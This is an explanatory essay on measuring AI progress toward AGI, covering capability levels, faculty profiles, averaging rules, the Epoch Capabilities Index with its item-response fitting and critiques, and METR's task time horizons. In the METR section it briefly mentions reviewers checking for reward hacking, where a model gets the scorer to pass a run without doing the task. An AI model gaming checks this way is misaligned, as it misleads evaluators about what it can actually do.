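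Tests designed for people can also mislead when machines take them. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number sequences with a gap, and could do nothing else. A person who is good at number sequences is usually good at other mental tasks, so a short test reveals a lot about a person. A few tests may not reveal as much about a machine, and finding out whether models' abilities share a common factor requires data on models. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring them from a few.

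### Levels and profiles

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single pass mark with a series of levels. They rated systems separately on performance and generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most mental tasks. They rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging and general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

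With the ladder, a forecaster can reword "AGI by 2030" as "competent AGI by 2030" or "expert AGI by 2030". But the ladder came without a set of tasks, so two people could still disagree about what "most" tasks included.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another framework from Google DeepMind, goes further towards a test. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to measure speed, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware.

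They propose to test a system in three steps:

1. Testers give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

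The second step would provide robust comparisons with human performance, which Burnell and colleagues say existing efforts lack. They cite the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues as one of those efforts. A full score in that framework represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested ability, and it isn't obvious how many well-educated adults would qualify.

Few people are above the median on all ten faculties, so requiring this of a system sets a much higher standard than matching an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. The true share is higher because the faculties are correlated in people.

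Percentiles also depend on who is in the sample. The 2023 ladder compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 protocol compares it with adults in general, so a mediocre translator of Finnish could be below the median on the ladder and near the top under the protocol. Percentiles give only rank, so once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise, however much it improves.

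Burnell and colleagues published their protocol without applying it to real systems. They illustrated their profiles with hypothetical systems, and judged existing benchmarks insufficient to profile real ones, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

A profile has ten scores, but judging "AGI by 2030" requires a yes or a no. Many people will want to average the scores, which can be done in several ways. The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of their reciprocals, so a very low score lowers it a lot.

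| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| All ten at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the system in the top row passes on the arithmetic mean but fails on the geometric and harmonic means. It scores higher than the balanced system in the bottom row on the arithmetic mean and slightly higher on the geometric, but clearly lower on the harmonic.

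Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He uses the generalised mean, which turns all three rules into one formula. For *n* scores *s*, it is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

*M*(*p*) is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain lowers the result. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

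He applied the coherence measure to a version of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain scores in which GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58 per cent. GPT-5 scored 24 per cent on the coherence measure, with a geometric mean of 16 per cent and a harmonic mean of 0. GPT-4 had an arithmetic mean of 27 per cent and scored 7 per cent on the coherence measure.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 per cent is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, and a product that includes a zero is zero, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of one billionth, the geometric mean would be about 8 per cent. The coherence measure is much less sensitive to the floor and would still be about 22 per cent with a true zero.

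The averaging rule also changes the apparent speed of progress. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that its score for storing memories rises from 0 to 30 per cent. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61, while the coherence measure, by his formula, rises from 24 to about 55.

The choice of average can even change the projected date of AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart, and a straight line through their arithmetic means reaches 100 per cent in late 2028, while one through their coherence scores reaches it in 2036. Two points are far too few for a forecast, but someone who drew these lines would call "AGI by 2030" true using the arithmetic mean and false using the coherence score.

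Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is close to the 10 or 18 per cent it scored, depending on the variant, on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test. This is weak evidence, since percentages on unrelated tests can be close by chance. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's results for November 2026. If scores on the two measures rise together, GPT-6.2 should have almost no weak domains left, which could be tested by scoring it on all ten domains.

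The right average depends on whether a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. The coherence measure gives that system about 38 per cent, which seems fairer if nothing can replace the missing memory. But developers already use workarounds, such as giving a model a very long text to consult. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "contortions" and say they are costly and fail on work that takes days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

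Testers could settle part of this by experiment. If systems that score low in one domain still fail at long projects that people manage, even with every available workaround, that supports a strict average. If they succeed, the arithmetic mean is closer to the truth. Until someone does this, it is safer to report the whole profile, as both groups recommend, and to set a minimum for each domain, such as "at least 80 per cent in every domain by the end of 2030", which doesn't require an average.

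### Whether a bad definition is worse than none

Some critics think a badly chosen operational definition does more harm than no definition. One compares it to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day. Anyone who adopted that definition would understand happiness less well than before. Similarly, defining intelligence as speed at arithmetic would make a pocket calculator superintelligent.

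Counting smiles is a bad measure of happiness, but it is specific enough for us to find that out. A researcher can compare the counts with what people say about their lives and find, for example, a waiter who smiles all day but hates the job. Early thermometers were also bad measures, and people improved them by finding where the readings disagreed. Nobody can check or improve a measure of general intelligence this way if everyone measures it privately.

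ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of the objection because it covers only one kind of puzzle and its makers never offered it as a definition of AGI. In the spring of 2025, leading models scored close to zero on it, which sceptics took as evidence that the models couldn't handle simple problems they hadn't seen before. Just over a year later, several models had passed 90 per cent. The claim that such models can't solve new puzzles of this kind is now false, although a sceptic can fairly say that this doesn't make them AGIs. Without the benchmark, both sides could have gone on citing their own impressions.

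The critics are right about definitions that people stop checking. If developers train models to do well on a measure, or a contract or law depends on it, the score may keep rising after it has stopped meaning much. The remedy is mostly careful wording. Others can check the claim that "GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on a ten-domain test", but "GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI" assumes that the test is complete and that its points are equal steps towards AGI.

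### Whether to drop AGI as a target

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. In their view, the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things, and such a vague goal encourages poor science. They recommend setting a larger number of more specific goals.

*A Definition of AGI* gives this view some support by listing milestones other than AGI. Besides Replacement AI, they include AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, and "Recursive AI", which can do all the research needed to build its successors without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of these could arrive before AGI, so anyone who watches only for AGI might miss the development that matters most to them.

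Separate goals still leave open the question of breadth. A hundred narrow systems could each meet one target while no single system could do a job that needs ten of those abilities together. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the faculties they list to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. That prediction could be wrong, but if it holds, a measure of breadth gives information that separate scores don't, which is a reason to keep measuring general ability, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

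A forecast often doesn't need the term "AGI". Some people who say "AGI by 2030" mean that employers will be able to replace most office workers, and others mean that AI will do AI research without people. Each group can state its prediction directly, with a test and a date, and data could then refute one prediction without refuting the other.

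## Combining many test scores into one capability scale

A measure of breadth has to combine results from many tests. Averaging works only if every system takes the same tests, and AI models rarely do. Most benchmarks reach *saturation* within a few years, meaning the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Researchers then move on to harder benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common. Epoch AI tries to solve this with the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model.

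A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others. Psychologists have studied whether the same is true of people for more than a century.

### The g factor in people and in models

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, influenced all the scores.

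To extract *g*, researchers first rescale the test scores so that every test has the same average and spread. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, then find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. This sum is the *first principal component*, and a person's value on it is their *g* score. The component's share of the total variation shows how much of the data one number can summarise. With ten tests, the share would be 10 per cent if the tests were uncorrelated, and (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55 per cent, if every pair correlated at 0.5.

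In people, a single common factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Different sets of tests also give nearly the same *g* scores, with correlations above 0.95. Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests would correlate even without a general ability if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. A measure of AI progress doesn't depend on settling this disagreement, because one number can summarise scores that rise and fall together, whatever the cause.

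Krakauer repeated the analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

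That figure is too high, because newer models are better at almost everything. Any two benchmarks on which scores have risen over the years will correlate, even if they have nothing else in common. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model fell above or below the line. The share dropped to 77 per cent, but every correlation stayed positive, so a model that scores above the trend on one test usually does so on the others. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found 66 per cent.

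The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. He divided the models by release date and analysed each group separately on four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the factor weakened because developers began to specialise, especially with models that reason at length before answering. But the 64 per cent comes from four models, too few for his test of significance, and he found no statistically reliable second factor in any group large enough to test. Saturation could also explain part of the fall. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations.

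Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores. The ten correlations between the five core benchmarks then averaged −0.24, and seven of them became negative. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the average would be about −0.25 even if what remained were pure noise. When five tests count about equally towards the general factor, subtracting it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one test must have a negative one elsewhere. The pairs that stayed positive, including competition mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with coding, are more informative.

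A single number fits test scores much less well when people and models share the scale. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, the graduate science benchmark, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both. In August 2026 a group of researchers therefore extended the ECI to four axes and placed nine groups of people on them, from average adults to committees of experts. This version gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four weights that set how much each ability counts.

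The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps), and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). At that time, the best models were ahead of every human group on the science axis, about level with skilled generalists on the agentic axis, and behind human experts on the fluid intelligence axis. Nobody had run the best models on the legacy QA tests.

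Four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one did. But the researchers had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs on the same data produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as able as generalists on every axis and that a new model probably improves on earlier ones in its family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The results are good evidence that comparing models with people takes more than one number, but much weaker evidence that these four axes are the right ones.

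When only models are compared, one number summarises most of the differences between them, so a common scale is worth building. A principal component can't provide that scale by itself. It is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so ten extra points near the top of a test count the same as ten in the middle, and calculating it requires scores from every model on every test.

### From chess ratings to test scores

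Chess players solved a similar problem, since most of them never play each other. Under the rating system that Arpad Elo designed, the chance that one player beats another is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the first player's rating minus the second's, and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives a 64 per cent chance, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,100 or 2,800 and 2,700. The zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, but the differences have a fixed meaning, because each one corresponds to definite odds of winning.

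A test question can take the place of one of the players. A model beats the question by answering it correctly, and the chance of that is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the question's difficulty and *e* is about 2.718. Apart from the size of the units, this is Elo's formula. Psychologists call it an *item response equation*, and they use such equations to compare pupils who sat different exams.

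The ECI uses a version with one more term, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

- **Score** is the fraction of the benchmark that the model is expected to get right.
- ***C*** is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI.
- ***D*** is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50 per cent.
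- ***α*** is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that point.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). It turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 and gives the curve its S shape.

Suppose two models take the same benchmark, with *α* = 1. Solving the equation for *C* − *D*, the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, gives the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). The first model scores 88 per cent, so its *C* − *D* is the logarithm of 0.88 / 0.12, or about 2. The second scores 27 per cent, so its *C* − *D* is the logarithm of 0.27 / 0.73, or about −1. The models are therefore about three units apart, whatever the benchmark's difficulty.

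The distance between two models on the scale depends on the slope as well as their scores. With *α* = 2, the same two scores would put the models only one and a half units apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
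|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating similarly capable models, but WeirdML works over a range of capabilities almost three times as wide.

### How the ECI joins unlike tests

Two tests can be put on the same scale if some models are scored on both. Suppose an old model is scored only on an easy test, a new model only on a hard one, and a third model, released between them, on both. Both tests have a slope of 1, and we set the easy test's difficulty at 0.

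| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | not taken | 88% | 5 |

The middle model's 88 per cent on the easy test puts it at 2. It scores 27 per cent on the hard test, so that test must be one unit above it, at 3. The new model is two units above the hard test, at 5. It is therefore six units ahead of the old model, although they have no test in common. The equation also predicts that the old model would score about 2 per cent on the hard test and the new model 99 per cent on the easy one.

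Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the values that come closest. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They left out release dates and computing power, so they didn't build in the steady rise in capability that they found.

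In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best one. Epoch AI reports the average of that range and an interval that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the equation is right. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent after adjustment for things like lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Scores outside those limits are less informative, because models well above a test's difficulty all get nearly the same mark, as do models well below it. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

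The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between them enter the equation. Multiplying them all by ten also changes nothing, provided every slope is divided by ten. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI sets these two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is 46 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15 per cent higher on the second, but these percentages are meaningless because they depend on where the zero is set.

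The single number predicts scores fairly well, explaining about 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had found the same pattern in a principal component analysis and called the second component "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

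Because the fit treats each benchmark as one item, the results also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions twice the weight, even though every model's answers stayed the same. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit individual questions, but many benchmarks don't have published results for each question.

### The curve fixes the gaps

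Epoch AI says that its scale, the ECI, is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This makes the ECI an interval scale, and anyone who uses it to argue that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down relies on this claim. Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, disputed this claim in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), arguing that the equal steps come from the equation and not from the models.

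His argument starts with the S-shaped curve. Epoch AI chose the logistic function to relate capability to benchmark scores because it is the standard one, not because anyone had discovered that the two are related this way. That choice determines how large a gap in capability each pair of scores represents. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50, 75 and 92 per cent on a benchmark. The table converts their scores into capabilities using the logistic curve, the cumulative normal curve (which is also S-shaped but flattens out sooner) and a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent.

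| Curve | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 1.34 | speeding up |
| Cumulative normal | 0.67 | 0.73 | speeding up slightly |
| Straight line | 0.25 | 0.17 | slowing down |

The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. The scores are the same throughout, and whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on the choice of curve.

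Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one test will be near the middle of a harder one, where the curves differ less. But Epoch AI also has to assume that all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. If models were improving more and more slowly, but each new benchmark separated them more finely than the last, scores on successive benchmarks could still rise at a steady pace. Benchmarks that each cover a wider range than the last could similarly hide rapid improvement. The fit can distinguish these cases from steady progress because it estimates a slope for every benchmark, but only under the assumption that the curves have the same shape.

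Lewis finds that assumption hard to believe. There is no obvious reason why science questions, chess puzzles and long coding tasks should all relate to general capability through the same curve, and some benchmark curves look more S-shaped than others. The assumption also affects how far we can trust the steeper rise since 2024 that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* attributes to reasoning models.

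If we drop the assumption and require only that a more capable model can expect to do at least as well on every benchmark, each benchmark's curve can have any shape that never goes down. We can then take any set of capabilities that fits the scores, stretch the top half of the scale to twice its length, and redraw each curve so that every model keeps the same expected score at its new position. All the predictions stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which version is right. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the models in order, so the scores can establish only that order.

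Psychologists know this weaker approach as Mokken scaling, after Robert Mokken. They have also tried a stricter approach, which goes back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and gives every question the same slope. An extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, just as extra Elo points do for the odds of winning against every opponent. This gives the units a definite meaning. The ECI's benchmarks don't have equal slopes. By Epoch AI's slopes, ten more ECI points multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

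Developers could perhaps assemble a set of benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis thinks that even then the resulting scale, though sound, would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions rather than capability. In chess, the odds of winning are close to a measure of skill, because being good at chess mostly consists of winning. But if one model outscores another in 99.9 per cent of programming contests, its odds are about a thousand to one, and few people would call it a thousand times better at programming. Odds are an imperfect measure even in chess, since the best engines no longer lose to people at all, which makes their odds infinite without making them infinitely better players.

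### Michell's objection

Psychologists have had the same dispute for much longer. According to Lewis, the psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that his colleagues' equations assume mental traits are quantities, when they ought to test whether this is true. IQ is the simplest case. Traditional IQ tests rank people by total score and then assign the ranks to points on a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the test-makers chose a bell curve, and people's answers couldn't have shown that the steps were unequal.

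Michell also noticed that item response equations can estimate the distances between people's abilities only when people answer inconsistently, for instance when someone slightly too good for a question sometimes gets it wrong. Imagine ten questions, each with its own cutoff, so that everyone above that ability gets the question right and everyone below it gets it wrong. The answers would sort people into eleven groups without error, but they wouldn't show how far apart the groups were. This is odd because, if the scale really measured distances, better questions should make the distances clearer, but perfect questions make them impossible to estimate.

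Lewis mentions a possible answer, which is that the "perfect" questions are less informative. A question with a sharp cut-off shows only which side of it a person is on, whereas a 70 per cent chance of success also gives some indication of how close they are. This answer works only if the inconsistency comes from ability itself. If it comes from ambiguous wording or errors in the answer key, the distances reflect flaws in the test. Benchmarks have many such flaws, so the objection applies to the ECI at least as much as to IQ.

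There is also less data for AI. A good test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions and thousands of people, while the ECI drew on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models when Lewis wrote. Lewis compares the ECI to attempts to place tests for different school years on one scale, which psychologists find notoriously difficult. Depending on the method, the gaps between children appear to widen or narrow as they get older, and there is little evidence for which is right.

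When Ho and colleagues included older data, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4, though many users had felt that the earlier jump was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that a stream of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse early data distorted the estimate. Lewis says the gaps are products of the equation and there was never much reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions. Without an independent measure of the two jumps, nobody can rule out any of these explanations.

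### How much of the picture survives

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. It fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8 per cent of the variation compared with 86.4 for the S-shaped curve. Lewis takes this as evidence that the data can't pick out the right curve. He accepts that it also supports the view that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture of models improving over time. He points out that a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank, so a graph that ignores the distances between models and keeps only their order looks similar.

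A correlation that high is less reassuring for claims about acceleration. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 also correlate at 0.97 with their squares, even though only the squares accelerate. Ho and colleagues' comparison also doesn't address Lewis's main worry, because both of their fits give every benchmark a curve of the same shape.

Someone could test that worry by simulating scores from models that improve at a steady rate, giving the benchmarks slightly different curves, and checking whether the standard fit shows an acceleration. If differences as small as those between real benchmarks produced one, the ECI would not be sufficient evidence of acceleration by itself. If it took much larger differences than real benchmarks have, the objection would matter much less in practice.

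Changing the curve doesn't change the order of the models, except where their scores are close. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 126, with a plausible range of 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162, with a range of 159 to 166. Any scale that preserves order keeps Claude Fable 5 ahead, and it also preserves some comparisons of gaps. For example, the gap from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 is always bigger than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because GPT-5 scores between the other two.

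Other comparisons need judgement. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude Fable 5 is about 12 points above GPT-5. The first gap is larger unless points above 150 are worth at least 1.6 times as much, on average, as points between 130 and 150. That is possible, but someone who believes it should give a reason. Lewis accepts that people can often rank large gaps without a proper unit. Most would agree that the gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland, though they would struggle to rank the gaps between the United Kingdom and several of its neighbours. Similarly, it can be reasonable to claim that one AI advance was much bigger than another, but a claim that it was 1.6 times as big depends on the curve.

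### Where the comparison with thermometers fails

Early thermometers had the same problem as the ECI. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people wanted to measure, so no single instrument covered the whole range. The liquids also expand at slightly different rates as they warm, so two thermometers with evenly spaced marks could agree at two points and disagree in between, and nobody could tell which was right. Scientists still developed an interval scale, and eventually one with a true zero. Lewis cites *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, for how they did it. They used imperfect instruments to improve their theories, used those theories to build better instruments, and repeated this many times. Finally, thermodynamics gave temperature a definition that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

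AI researchers could hope to do the same, and they have some advantages over psychologists. A model doesn't get tired or remember the last test, and experimenters can copy it, reset it or disable parts of it. Language models also get better at predicting text in a very regular way as computing power increases, which might be the beginning of a theory.

The scientists who worked on temperature started from a better position than people measuring AI capability. People broadly agree about which of two objects is hotter but disagree sharply about how impressive the latest model is. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave nearly the same readings over most of their shared range, so it made sense to treat the differences as small errors. AI measures differ even on the rough shape of progress. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, while the length of task that models can complete has grown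 exponentially. Calling one a slightly distorted version of the other wouldn't settle which is closer to capability.

Scientists could also return to melting ice and boiling water, which stayed the same whatever thermometer they used. The ECI's fixed points are two AI models, whose scores set the zero and the unit but don't show whether the steps between them are equal. Its benchmarks aren't stable either, because their makers design them to separate current models. Human performance might provide better anchors, since people change much more slowly than models. The four-axis index included an attempt at this, but it had only a handful of human results for agentic work, where the placement of people varied most between runs. A more direct approach is to measure each task's difficulty independently of model scores, such as by how long a person needs to do it.

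## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It gives models the same tasks, mostly in software. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones.

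The main appeal of this measure is that its unit is time. Most people have a good idea of what two hours of work is, but an ECI score of 150 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale. Time also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that a horizon has doubled.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

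### From tasks to a horizon

METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and looking up a fact online might take four minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task in which programmers take about eight hours to write custom code for Nvidia chips to handle trade executions, without changing what the program does. A task also mustn't split easily into independent pieces. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

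To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29 per cent of METR's 228 tasks had no valid timing, for instance because too few people had succeeded. METR used an expert's figure for those.

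METR then connects the model to a harness that gives it tools, and adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks. After that, it runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for *reward hacking*, which here means getting the scoring program to pass a run without doing the task. The reviewers rescore any runs where this happened. METR also checks that the model had enough budget to finish.

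The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

- ***p*** is the model's chance of success.
- ***t*** is the time that people need for the task.
- ***α*** is higher for a more capable model.
- ***β*** is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success, which are zero when the chance of success is 50 per cent. Each doubling of task length lowers them by *β*. The equation is close to the item response equation behind the ECI, except that a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes people instead of by the models' own scores.

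### A model with a one-hour horizon

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is an hour halved twice, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or a 77 per cent chance. A four-hour task is an hour doubled twice, so the log-odds are −1.2, or a 23 per cent chance.

| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
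| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon. An 80 per cent chance has log-odds of about 1.39, and dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives about 2.3, so we have to halve the hour 2.3 times. The same model therefore has a horizon of an hour at 50 per cent reliability and about 12 minutes at 80 per cent. The gap is about as wide for real models. When METR first tested GPT-5, it reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.56.

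Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon can have different success rates on shorter and longer tasks. If the model in the example had a slope of 1.2, its 80 per cent horizon would be 27 minutes, and it would succeed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones.

The equation would also give a 99 per cent horizon of about 18 seconds for the original model. METR doesn't report one. It says that measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result.

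The curve describes tasks of a given length on average, and individual tasks vary a lot around it. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If only length mattered, a model's repeated runs at a task would all have the same outcome about 60 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 83 per cent. Six runs at one task therefore give much less information than one run at each of six tasks, and the number of tasks limits the precision of a horizon more than the number of runs does.

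### From 170 tasks to a week of work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a March 2025 paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the first version of the test. Only 14 of its 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, and by the end of the year there were few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. It calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing a random selection of its tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each selection. If a model fails very few tasks, the estimate of where its success rate falls to half differs from one selection to the next, so the upper limit can be very high.

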